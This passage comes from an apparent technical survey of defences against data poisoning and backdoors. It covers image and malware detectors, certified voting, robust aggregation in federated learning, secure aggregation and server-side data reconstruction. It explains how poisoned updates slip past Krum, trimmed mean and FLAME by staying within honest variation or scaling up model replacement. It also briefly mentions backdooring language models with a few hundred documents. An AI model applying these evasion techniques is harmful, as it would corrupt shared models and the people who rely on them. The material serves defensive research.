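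In the main tests on CIFAR-10, usually with 10% of the training data poisoned, no attack succeeded more than 2% of the time after HARVEY. With ResNet-18, a common image network, average accuracy was 93.6%, almost the same as without any defence. On the same network, at least one attack succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the four competing methods. HARVEY took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. One competitor, which first trains without labels for 1,000 passes, took 19 hours.

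Zhao and Wressnegger's method doesn't need a set of images known to be clean, but it discards some clean images along with the poisoned ones. Against a simple patch trigger, it flagged all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones, and accuracy fell by only half a point. Losing that many clean images is worthwhile when a tenth of the dataset is poisoned, but less so when only a few dozen images are.

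### Detectors that start from a few clean samples

Two detectors published in 2026 again require a trusted clean set, though a small one. Lin and colleagues designed RPP for collections in which some classes are much larger than others, such as medical records with far more healthy patients than sick ones. Older methods need enough samples in each class to measure what is normal for it. In one test on handwritten digits, activation clustering found 62% of the poisoned samples when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times as large.

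RPP examines each sample separately. The operator adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's output changes. A trigger is usually strong enough to survive the noise, so the output for a poisoned image stays almost the same, while the output for a clean image tends to change more. If $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the possible labels, and $e_1,\dots,e_J$ are the random noises, the score is

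$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_y\,\big|p_y(x)-p_y(x+e_j)\big|$$

RPP flags images with low scores, and its standard version uses three noisy copies of each image. Suppose the network gives the label "bird" to a poisoned image with probability 0.99, and to its noisy copies with probabilities 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. If no other probability changes more, the score is 0.01. A clean image whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.4.

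The operator scores 100 clean images and sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. If the clean images in the collection are like these 100, each has about a 6 in 101 chance of scoring at or below the threshold, which limits the false-positive rate to roughly 6%. Lin and colleagues also proved that RPP detects any trigger above a certain size, provided that noise lowers the network's confidence in the attacker's label.

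RPP's false-positive rate exceeded the 6% limit in most tests. On CIFAR-10, with the largest class twice the size of the smallest, RPP found 87 to 97% of the poison across ten kinds of attack, including 87% for both of Qi and colleagues' attacks. Its false-positive rate in these tests ranged from 3 to 25%. The rate may be high because the network trained on the images under inspection but not on the 100 reference images. The network's predictions may be more confident on images it trained on, which would make clean ones look suspiciously stable. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, RPP found 52 to 100% of the poison.

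Lin and colleagues also attacked their own method with a weaker trigger and enough extra poisoned samples to keep the attack effective. Recall was still 99.7% on balanced data but fell to 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses more clean data, 30 images per class by default. For each suspect sample, it finds the weighted average of the clean images' features that is closest to the sample's features. It then subtracts this average and examines the remainder, called the residual. In the example where spectral signatures failed, suppose the operator has clean reference samples at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The subtraction removes the large vertical variation, so only poisoned samples have a nonzero residual. Ordinary clean samples match one of the references exactly, which leaves a residual of zero. The best match for a poisoned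 sample at (0.5, 0) is half of each reference, which gives (0, 0) and leaves a residual of (0.5, 0).

Some clean samples also leave a large residual, because 30 images can't cover everything a class may contain. SCR therefore looks for a shift shared by many samples in a class, and examines individual samples only in classes where that shift is unusually large. Without this class selection, the false-positive rate rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%.

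In tests with nine to twelve attacks on each of three image datasets, SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every attack, including Adap-Blend. SPECTRE found an average of 86% on CIFAR-10 and about 66% on each of the other two datasets, even though the testers supplied the poisoned class and the number of samples to look for. SCR removed nothing from datasets that had no poisoned samples.

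When 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 were poisoned with a patch trigger, SCR caught 491 of them but also flagged about 505 clean images, a precision of 49%. If all the flagged images came from the attacked class, SCR removed about a tenth of that class's clean images. In the retraining tests, accuracy on the attacked class was 93.0% after SCR and 95.3% when only the poisoned images were removed.

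The trusted set also grows with the number of classes, from 300 images for CIFAR-10 to 6,000 for a dataset with 200 classes. SCR compares each class with the typical class, so it relies on the attacker choosing a single target label. If an attacker poisoned many classes at once, the shift in each might no longer look unusual. Yang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### Why no detector can work on data alone

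Khaddaj and colleagues gave a more general reason for these trade-offs in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They argued that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from an ordinary feature that predicts a label without some assumption about the data.

A training set might contain 250 photographs labelled "bird" in which a small yellow tag is visible. An attacker may have added the tag so that the model will classify anything with a yellow tag as a bird. Or the photographs may come from biologists who put yellow tags on the birds they study. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, any program that sees only the training set must give the same answer for both, even with more computing power or a better network. It will either miss the attack or discard the biologists' photographs.

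In most real attacks the collections would differ somehow, for instance because the tagged images show cars. But a detector that uses this difference relies on already being able to tell cars from birds, or on the attacker using wrong labels. Every method needs some assumption of this kind. Activation clustering relies on the poison forming a separate group, spectral signatures on its lying far from the clean samples, and HARVEY on its being easy to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues built a detector on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A trusted clean set adds information from outside the collection, which is why SCR can do better with 30 images per class than methods that have only the suspect data. A clean set would not settle the case of the yellow tags unless it included some of the biologists' birds.

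The problem occurs in practice in ordinary networks. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patterns that act like triggers in normally trained models. It then applied activation clustering to sets of clean images and to mixed sets that also contained images with such patterns. The scores for the clean and mixed sets overlapped, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

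### Wrong labels on ordinary files

Poisoned data in malware detection can violate the assumptions of methods that look for backdoored samples. Developers often train malware detectors on files labeled by antivirus scanners, because nobody can examine millions of files by hand. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can submit altered files that the scanners mislabel but that look almost unchanged to the malware detector being trained. The attacker needs no access to that detector or its training data. The attack uses no trigger and aims to make the trained detector miss a specific piece of malware or block a specific legitimate program, without modifying either file.

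The experiments used 30 malicious and 30 harmless target files and eight detectors, with labels that combined the verdicts of 13 scanners. For each target, poisoned files equal to 0.06% of the training data were enough for an average attack success rate of 92%. Overall performance on clean files fell by no more than 0.15 points.

Yang and colleagues then tried six defences, including spectral signatures, the sphere and slab filters and a filter based on training loss. The filters removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, far more than the poison for any single target, but the attack still succeeded 82 to 87% of the time. These filters detect unusual features or unusual behaviour during training, but in this attack the files and their features are ordinary and only the labels are wrong. The result therefore shows that an operator can't rely on these filters against poison in general, but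 it is weak evidence about how well they find backdoors. Such detectors have also mostly failed on the training data of language models.

The malware researchers recommend measures that depend less on what each file looks like. An operator can record where files came from, limit the number of near-identical files, and run or manually inspect any files the scanners disagree on.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, propose protecting the likely targets instead, because they hold that targeted attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. They ran 900 attacks on 100 photographs of aeroplanes, testing each attack on eight separately trained networks. Of these attacks, 59% succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Photographs that a clean network sometimes misclassifies during training tend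 to be easier to attack than those it classifies correctly throughout. An operator can measure this before any attack and give the vulnerable inputs extra protection. However, the main measurement on CIFAR-10 took 100 training runs, and the operator must know in advance which inputs matter. The work does not cover backdoors, whose success depends more on the trigger than on the image.

### Outvoting the poison

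Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), one of the six defences in the malware study, limits how much any one sample can affect the system instead of trying to find poison. The operator divides the training data into, for example, 50 separate parts and trains one model on each. The 50 models then vote on how to classify each new input. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part according to the sample's own content, so adding a sample changes only one part.

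Suppose that 36 models vote "malware" and 14 vote "harmless". Ten inserted samples can reach at most ten models. In the worst case all ten switch from "malware" to "harmless", and the vote becomes 26 to 24. The answer is still "malware", whatever the samples contain and however cleverly the attacker chose them. An eleventh could produce a tie. In general, if the leading label has $a$ votes and the next has $b$, the result is safe as long as the number of inserted samples is less than

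$$\frac{a-b}{2}$$

This is a certified defence that, unlike the certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues, needs no clean data and works for neural networks. It also doesn't depend on the poison looking unusual, so the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues doesn't affect it. If the attacker can alter existing samples as well as add new ones, each alteration may affect both the part that the old version leaves and the part that the new version enters. The same vote then withstands any five alterations.

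The protection lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. On CIFAR-10, that is about 1,000 images, or 100 per class. Voting corrects some of the individual models' mistakes, but it can't make up for what they had too few examples to learn. Accuracy drops most on rare cases, since a kind of sample that occurs 20 times in the collection will be missing from at least 30 of the 50 parts.

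Training need not take much more computation than usual if each model makes the same number of passes over its small part of the data. Running the system takes much more because every input has to go through 50 models. The operator also has to store them all.

Splitting the training data into more parts can protect against more poison but leaves each model with less data. In the malware study, Yang and colleagues used only five parts, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. Even a unanimous vote of five models is safe against only two inserted samples. In a training set of 100,000 files, the study's poisoning rate of 0.06% would mean 60 inserted files per target. To guarantee the right answer against those 60 files, an operator would need at least 121 models, all in agreement, each trained on less than 1% of the data. The operator would need at least 501 models to guarantee it against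 the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to put a backdoor into language models.

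## Servers that see model updates instead of data, 2017 to 2026

Filters, clustering and voting all require the training samples. A federated server receives only model updates, and each update combines the effects of all of a client's samples. If 50 of a client's 500 photographs are poisoned, the server gets a single list of numbers and can't separate the effect of those 50 from the rest. It can only use the update, discard it or reduce its influence.

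Computer scientists were already studying a similar problem in data centres. Companies had begun to split the training of large models among many processors (Google reportedly used 16,000 for one image classifier in 2012), and some processors crash or return wrong results. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) asked how training could continue despite Byzantine faults, in which some machines send arbitrary numbers and may even coordinate with one another.

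Their solution was easy to apply to federated learning, where a server also combines updates from many machines. But it assumes that all honest machines draw their samples at random from the same data. A data centre operator can arrange this, but a federated server can't, because hospitals treat different patients and phone users type different things.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues first proved that averaging can't tolerate even one malicious participant, who can choose an update that cancels everyone else's and produces any result they want. The server could instead use the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers working together can defeat this rule. One sends an extreme update that moves the average far from the honest clients' updates, and the other submits that average as its update, which then has the smallest total squared distance.

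Their own rule, Krum, takes its name from a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine Empire. It leaves distant updates out of the calculation. With $n$ clients, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, the server

1. measures the squared distance between every pair of updates;
2. finds, for each update $\Delta_i$, the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it, written $N_i$;
3. adds up the squared distances to those neighbours:

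$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

4. applies the update with the lowest score to the shared model and discards the others.

Krum requires that $2f+2<n$, so each score includes more neighbours than there are attackers. A few attackers therefore can't get low scores just by sending nearly identical updates far from everyone else's.

Suppose a model has one parameter, five clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, and the server assumes one attacker. Each update's score then covers its two nearest neighbours.

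| Update | Nearest neighbours | Score |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 77.44 + 79.21 = 156.65 |

The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie, so Krum picks the one from the lower-numbered client, here 1.0. If the client that sent 10 is an attacker, this is a good result, because 1.0 is close to the honest average of 1.05, whereas the average of all five updates is 2.84.

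Now suppose nobody is attacking and the clients are five hospitals. The one that sent 10 treats children, for whom the shared model works badly. The right answer is then the average of all five updates, 2.84. But the numbers are the same as before, so Krum again uses 1.0. The children's hospital will probably be the outlier in the next round too, and its patients' data may never influence the model.

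Even when all the clients are similar, Krum uses one update and discards the rest. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates instead. Its theory was still a subject of research in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

The proof that Krum works also requires the honest updates to agree closely. Let $g$ be the true update and $D$ the typical distance between an honest client's update and $g$. The guarantee holds only if

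$$\eta(n,f)\,D<\lVert g\rVert$$

where $\eta$ is a factor that depends on the number of clients and attackers. For five clients and one attacker it is about 4.2, and for 50 clients and ten attackers it is about 20. Clients that draw from the same data can make $D$ smaller by computing each update from more samples. If their data differ, more samples won't bring their updates together.

### The trimmed mean, FLTrust and FLAME

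The trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analysed in 2018, works on each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter, discards the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest, and averages the rest, where $m$ is the number of attackers it assumes. In the example with five clients, it discards 0.9 and 10 and averages the others to get 1.1. This method uses more of the clients' updates than Krum does, but it also discards values from the children's hospital.

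FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues published in 2020, compares the clients with a standard of the server's own. The server needs a small trusted clean set. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SoK*, a review with its own benchmark, the server trains the shared model on this set in every round and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score based on the angle $\theta_i$ between the client's update and $\Delta_0$:

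$$S_i=\max(0,\cos\theta_i)$$

An update in the same direction as the server's scores 1, and one at a right angle or pointing backwards scores 0. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by the scores:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_i S_i}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

For example, if the server's update is (1, 0) and three clients send (2, 0), (3, 4) and (−5, 0), their scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. The third client therefore has no influence, however large its update is. Rescaling turns the first two updates into (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their weighted average is (0.85, 0.3).

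FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because it measures every client against the clean set. But it gives little or no weight to a client whose honest data push the model in a direction that the clean set doesn't. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy guarantee of federated learning. That seems too strong, because the server's operator could collect samples from its own staff or from volunteers. The harder problem is making those samples resemble client data that the server has never seen.

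FLAME, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2022, defends against backdoors and needs no clean data. The server groups the updates by direction and keeps those that point roughly the same way. It then shortens any update longer than the median to the median length, averages the results, and adds random noise to the model to weaken any remaining backdoor. In the example with five clients, FLAME keeps all the updates because they point the same way. The median length is 1.1, so the server shortens the updates of length 1.2 and 10 to 1.1, and the average before the noise is 1.04. The children's hospital now has some influence, though no more than any other client can have.

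### Malicious updates that look ordinary

*How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2020) showed that defences had to do more than ensure that training still arrived at a good model, which was the standard Blanchard and colleagues had used. A backdoored model can meet that standard because it performs well on ordinary inputs.

Their attack, model replacement, exploits the weakness of averaging. The attacker trains a backdoor into a copy of the shared model and enlarges the resulting update so that averaging brings the shared model close to that copy. The attack can succeed in a single round. When Dao and colleagues tested a one-round attack of this kind on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 99.4% of the time against a plain average.

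A server can counter enlarged updates by limiting the length of every update. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can train the backdoor with a penalty for looking unusual, so that its update resembles an honest client's. The attacker then has less influence in each round and may need to take part in more rounds.

Honest updates vary because each client computes its update from different samples. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch and colleagues, 2019) showed that a malicious update can stay within that variation on every parameter and still do harm.

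The reason is that small differences on many parameters add up to a large distance. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates typically differ from their average by 0.01 on each. The distance from an honest update to the average is then $0.01\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=10$, and two honest updates are about 14 apart. A malicious update that differs from the average by 0.005 on every parameter is 5 from the average and about 11 from each honest update. It is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum would choose it. The trimmed mean would also usually keep its values, because they are not extreme. The honest deviations mostly cancel when the server averages them, but the malicious ones all push the model the same way every round.

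In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the attack reduced average accuracy across the defences from 95% to 58% on handwritten digits, but only from 71% to 70% on CIFAR-10, where its automatically calculated deviation was too small to matter. Clients that simply sent random noise reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50%.

### Honest clients with different data

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that these rules can fail even without an attacker. In their simplest example, there is an odd number of clients, and about half send +1 while the rest send −1. The right answer is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, because no client is typical of the group.

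They then trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients. Some digits were much rarer than others, and each client's data differed from the rest. The model reached 98.8% accuracy with plain averaging, 89.9% with Krum, and 80.4% with the median, which takes the middle value for each parameter. The Krum and median models had mostly learned only the two or three most common digits. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found a larger gap in *Back to the Drawing Board*, where 1,000 clients with differing data trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 86.6% with averaging and 46.9% with Krum. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost almost no accuracy in the same comparison.

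An attacker can exploit these differences without sending anything abnormal. In the "mimic" attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, 5 of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client. No detector can recognise the copies by their content, since they are identical to an honest update. They make that client's data look more typical than they are. When the clients' data differed, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, while plain averaging still reached 93%.

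Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that no rule can avoid the problem completely. Let $\delta$ be the share of malicious clients, $\rho$ the typical difference between two honest updates, $\bar\Delta$ the average of the honest updates and $\hat\Delta$ the result of the rule. The smallest expected error that any rule can guarantee is of the order

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\Delta-\bar\Delta\rVert^2\ \approx\ \delta\rho^2$$

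up to a constant factor. With 10% malicious clients, the combined update can therefore be off by about a third of the typical difference between two honest clients.

With the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, for example, the right answer is 1.05 if the client that sent 10 is an attacker and 2.84 if it is the children's hospital. A rule that receives only the five numbers gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.89 in one of them. The argument resembles the one about birds with yellow tags, except that here the server has even less information. The error disappears only if the honest updates agree, which can happen when the clients' data differ little or when the model is large enough to fit every client's data at once.

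To get closer to the limit, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies a rule such as Krum to the group averages. These averages resemble one another more than the original updates do, but one attacker contaminates a whole group. With 20 clients, two attackers and groups of two, the share of contaminated inputs can rise from 10% to 20%.

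Bucketing showed large improvements in the experiments that introduced it. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, however, it was the worst defence against general damage, with an average accuracy of 41% on CIFAR-10 compared with 57% for a plain average. The guarantee for bucketing with Krum holds only if at most a quarter of the inputs are contaminated. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, even groups of two can exceed that limit, which may explain the result.

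Theorists have since tightened these bounds. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved a bound for a slightly modified Krum that holds whenever fewer than half of the $n$ clients are malicious. With $f$ malicious clients, its constant is $6\big(1+\tfrac{f}{n-2f}\big)$, which is 8 for one attacker among five clients and 18 for two. Better proofs can't remove the basic limit, because the server still can't tell an attacker from an honest hospital with unusual data.

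### Testing many defences in the same way

Most of these defences looked strong in the papers that introduced them, but Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 defence papers and found reasons to doubt such results. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is hard to poison. About half gave every client the same mix of data, and 40% used only simple attacks such as random noise or wrong labels. Only 24% tested federations with very many clients.

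These choices strongly affect the results. With 20% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. When Khan and colleagues made the clients' data less alike in a test on images of clothing, accuracy with the trimmed mean fell only from 88% to 86% without an attack. Under one attack it fell from 80% to 59%, because the honest updates were more spread out and malicious ones could differ more without standing out. They also tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients that depart from the prediction. It found every attacker on MNIST but none on FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting in which each client is a different writer.

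Dao and colleagues built *BackFed* to test backdoors under the same conditions, and found mistakes in the code of earlier studies. One attack had been giving pixels values outside the possible range, and it became much weaker after they corrected the error.

Their server is honest and can read every update, but has no clean data. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, data differ across the 100 clients, the attacker controls 10 of them, and the server picks 10 clients at random each round. The attack begins when the model is already trained and lasts 300 rounds. A malicious client poisons about a third of its training samples whenever the server picks it. The table gives success rates for this attack with a fixed trigger, for a one-round attack with enlarged updates, and for IBA, which optimises its trigger during training.

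| Server's rule | Fixed trigger, many rounds | Fixed trigger, one round | IBA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 100% |
| Limit on update length | 48.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | not reported | 100% |

Krum worked very well against the patient attack and badly against the sudden one, while the trimmed mean did the reverse. The trimmed mean removes the extreme values in enlarged updates. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum fails against these updates because they lie close to one another, as did the similar emails that passed the nearest-neighbour filter. The condition $2f+2<n$ should prevent this, so the round probably contained more attackers than the server was configured for.

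The trimmed mean did worse against the patient attack than no defence did. It probably kept the malicious values, which were less extreme, and discarded honest values that would have counteracted the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. The average success rate of seven data-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 was 62% with the trimmed mean and 58% with plain averaging.

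Of these rules, only the robust learning rate made any difference against IBA. It reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. The backdoor still reached 100% success in some rounds, and even with no attacker, a model trained with this rule was only 28% accurate, compared with 75% for plain averaging. Krum reduced accuracy to 68%.

The 100% figures for IBA also need careful interpretation, because its trigger imitates the natural features of the attacker's chosen class and fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. Inspecting updates could not prevent that part of the attack.

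FLAME had a recall of 11.5% and a precision of 4.1% on the fixed trigger. Flagging updates at random would have given a precision of about 15% in the rounds that contained an attacker, so FLAME was evidently removing honest clients with unusual data and keeping most of the attackers. In rounds without any attacker, it flagged 39% of the honest updates. Multi-Krum did much better, with a precision and recall of 83%, but Dao and colleagues had given it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know.

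Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, recommend FLAME after benchmarking 17 defences against 15 attacks across 2,040 combinations of settings. On CIFAR-10, it held the attacks on data to an average success rate of 18%. In their simulation every client takes part in every round, whereas Dao and colleagues choose ten at random and attack a model that is already trained. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested them separately.

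FLTrust was the best defence against general damage in the same benchmark. Its accuracy on handwritten digits averaged 92%, compared with 62% for plain averaging. When the clients' data differed, it averaged about 80% over both image collections, compared with about 66% for the next best defence. The clean set was less useful against hidden behaviour. On CIFAR-10, attacks on data still succeeded 46% of the time with FLTrust, compared with 9% with Krum. However, in one version of training, Krum's accuracy under these attacks was 73% when all clients had similar data but only 45% when they did not. Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no robust defence exists for clients with different data.

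These benchmarks mostly test what a server can do alone. Only one of the 17 defences in *BackFed* runs on the clients, so its results give little evidence about clients that check or repair the model themselves. The benchmarks also assume that the server can read each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts and Google argued in 2021 that researchers were defending against an unrealistic attacker. Earlier papers had assumed that up to a quarter or even half of the clients were malicious. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach a quarter.

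An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, or rent or build a large network of hacked devices. They would then need to avoid detection and keep their code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone with such a network could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the company might reach more phones, but would probably also control the server, and then no server-side defence would help. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that at most 0.1% of clients would poison their data and at most 0.01% would manipulate their updates.

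At these levels, most rounds contain no attacker. If 0.01% of all phones are malicious and the server picks 50 phones per round, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious phone. In the main tests in *BackFed*, about two rounds in three include an attacker.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that try to reduce overall accuracy, including stronger ones they designed. When the server took a plain average of client updates, poisoned data on 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and manipulated updates from 0.01% of clients reduced it to 82.9%. On a dataset of shopping records, manipulated updates reduced accuracy by nine percentage points, which a company would certainly notice if it knew what accuracy to expect.

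Limiting the length of each update removed most of the remaining damage. If an update $\Delta$ is longer than a limit $\tau$, the server multiplies it by $\tau/\lVert\Delta\rVert$. With a limit of 1.5, the five updates in the earlier example become 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and their average is 1.14. Attacks on servers that used such a limit generally reduced accuracy by less than one point, even when 1% of the clients were malicious. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did no better. The limit also takes little more computation than averaging, whereas Krum compares every pair of clients, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 phones.

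Later evidence supports the argument for this kind of attack. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with about 300,000 users as clients. An attack controlling 20% of the clients seriously damaged a plain average, but one controlling less than 5% had no effect. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr took part in both studies, so the confirmation isn't independent, but the dataset was new and much closer to a real deployment than MNIST.

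The case for simple defences is weaker for backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left out. In *BackFed*, limiting the length of updates stopped the one-round attack but reduced the multi-round attack's success rate only from 58% to 49%. On FEMNIST, with 3,550 clients, it made no useful difference. A backdoored update can have an ordinary length. In these tests, 10% of the clients were malicious, a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data. Neither these tests nor the experiments with realistic shares show whether a backdoor would survive in a federation of a billion phones.

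A federation of ten hospitals doesn't get the same protection from its size. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such federations because hospitals and banks sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. They also found that poisoned data from the institutions' customers or patients had no effect on overall accuracy, even when the server used plain averaging. These are reasonable grounds for accepting the risk of general damage, but they depend on trust in the members and don't help the server detect an attack.

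The 0.1% estimate also assumes that an attacker has to pay for every client it corrupts. That doesn't hold for the firms in *ProtegoFed*, since one batch of poisoned data planted on a public website can reach most of them.

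## Why contributors may not trust the server, 2017 to 2026

Krum, FLTrust and FLAME all need access to each client's update. A client that agrees to this has to trust that the server won't extract private data from the update, that the server's filter won't reveal the client's data to anyone else, and that the model it gets back was trained honestly. Liu, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *SPFL* for moving the defence to the clients, partly because most server-side methods assume the server is honest.

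A contributor's update can be exposed even if the server's operator is honest. Wei and Liu point out that encryption protects an update while it travels, but the server has to decrypt it before combining it with the others. Someone who has broken into the server can then read it in memory.

An update can reveal details of the client's data. A model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard usually has some parameters for each word in its vocabulary, and training changes them only if the word occurs in the client's text. The update therefore shows anyone who reads it which words the phone's owner recently typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) used this example to explain why a server should see only the sum of the updates, which is all it needs for averaging.

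### Masks that cancel

The full protocol followed a year later, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017). Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, a mask. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If $x_u$ is the update of client $u$, and $s_{u,v}$ is the mask it shares with client $v$, then client $u$ sends

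$$y_u = x_u+\sum_{v>u}s_{u,v}-\sum_{v<u}s_{v,u}\pmod R$$

The last part means the numbers wrap around at $R$, like hours on a clock. Suppose $R$ is 100 and three clients have the updates 7, 4 and 2. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 35, clients 1 and 3 share 80, and clients 2 and 3 share 51.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7 | +35 +80 | 22 |
| 2 | 4 | −35 +51 | 20 |
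| 3 | 2 | −80 −51 | 71 |

The server adds 22, 20 and 71 to get 113, which wraps around to 13. This is the sum of the three updates, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing more, since any other three updates that add up to 13 could have produced the same messages with different masks. Real updates contain fractions and negative numbers, so clients convert them to whole numbers in a fixed range before masking each parameter separately.

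Phones often lose their connection partway through a round, which would leave some masks uncancelled. Each client therefore splits the secrets behind its masks into pieces and gives one piece to each of the other clients. If enough clients remain, the server can collect their pieces and remove the masks of a client that has dropped out. A second mask protects a client if the server falsely reports that the client has dropped out.

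All this roughly doubles the data each client sends. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, the factor was 1.73. The server takes much longer when clients drop out. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 parameters, it needed two seconds when everyone stayed and 143 seconds when 30% dropped out.

The server could also cheat by inventing clients. If it had invented clients 2 and 3 in the example, it would know their masks and could work out client 1's update. The version of the protocol meant to withstand a dishonest server therefore needs an independent register of the clients' identities.

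### The sum hides poison as well

If client 3 is malicious and changes its update from 2 to 60, it sends 29 instead of 71. Both numbers look random to the server, so neither is suspicious. The sum rises from 13 to 71, which might alert a server that expects a small number, but the server can't tell which of the three clients is responsible. If client 3 only doubles its update to 4, the sum is 15, which doesn't look unusual.

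Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol doesn't check whether clients' inputs are reasonable. They expected the server to recognise an obviously wrong sum and repeat the round with other clients, but warned that an input twice its true size would be hard to detect. A backdoor can also leave the sum looking ordinary.

Secure aggregation therefore rules out most of the server's defences. The server can't measure the distances between updates for Krum or sort the updates for the trimmed mean. Even the limit on update length that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommended requires the server to measure every update. Clients could shorten their own updates, but a malicious client would skip this step. Clients could in principle prove that their updates are within the limit without revealing them. In 2017 one such proof would have taken more computation than the rest of the protocol,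 but secure enclaves and proofs that take less computation have since made it easier to check updates while keeping them private.

### A server that alters the model

The protection clients get in return depends on what the server sends them. A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies the input $x$ by its weights and adds a number called the bias. When a single sample activates the neuron, training changes the weights by $c\,x$ and the bias by $c$, where $c$ depends on the network's error, so dividing the weight change by the bias change gives back the sample. For example, if $x$ is (0.2, 0.8) and $c$ is 0.5, the weights change by (0.1, 0.4) and the bias by 0.5, and the ratio is (0.2, 0.8). If a second sample, (0.6, 0.4), also activates the neuron and has the same $c$, the ratio is (0.4, 0.6), which is the average of the two samples and matches neither.

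An honest-but-curious server can recover a sample if it happens to be the only one in the batch that activates a particular neuron. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest server can make this happen much more often by altering the weights before sending them to clients. The table gives the share of a client's samples that the server recovered exactly, with a batch of 100 samples and a layer of 1,000 neurons.

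| Data | Unaltered weights | Altered weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 26% | 54% |
| ImageNet photographs | 22% | 46% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25% | 65% |

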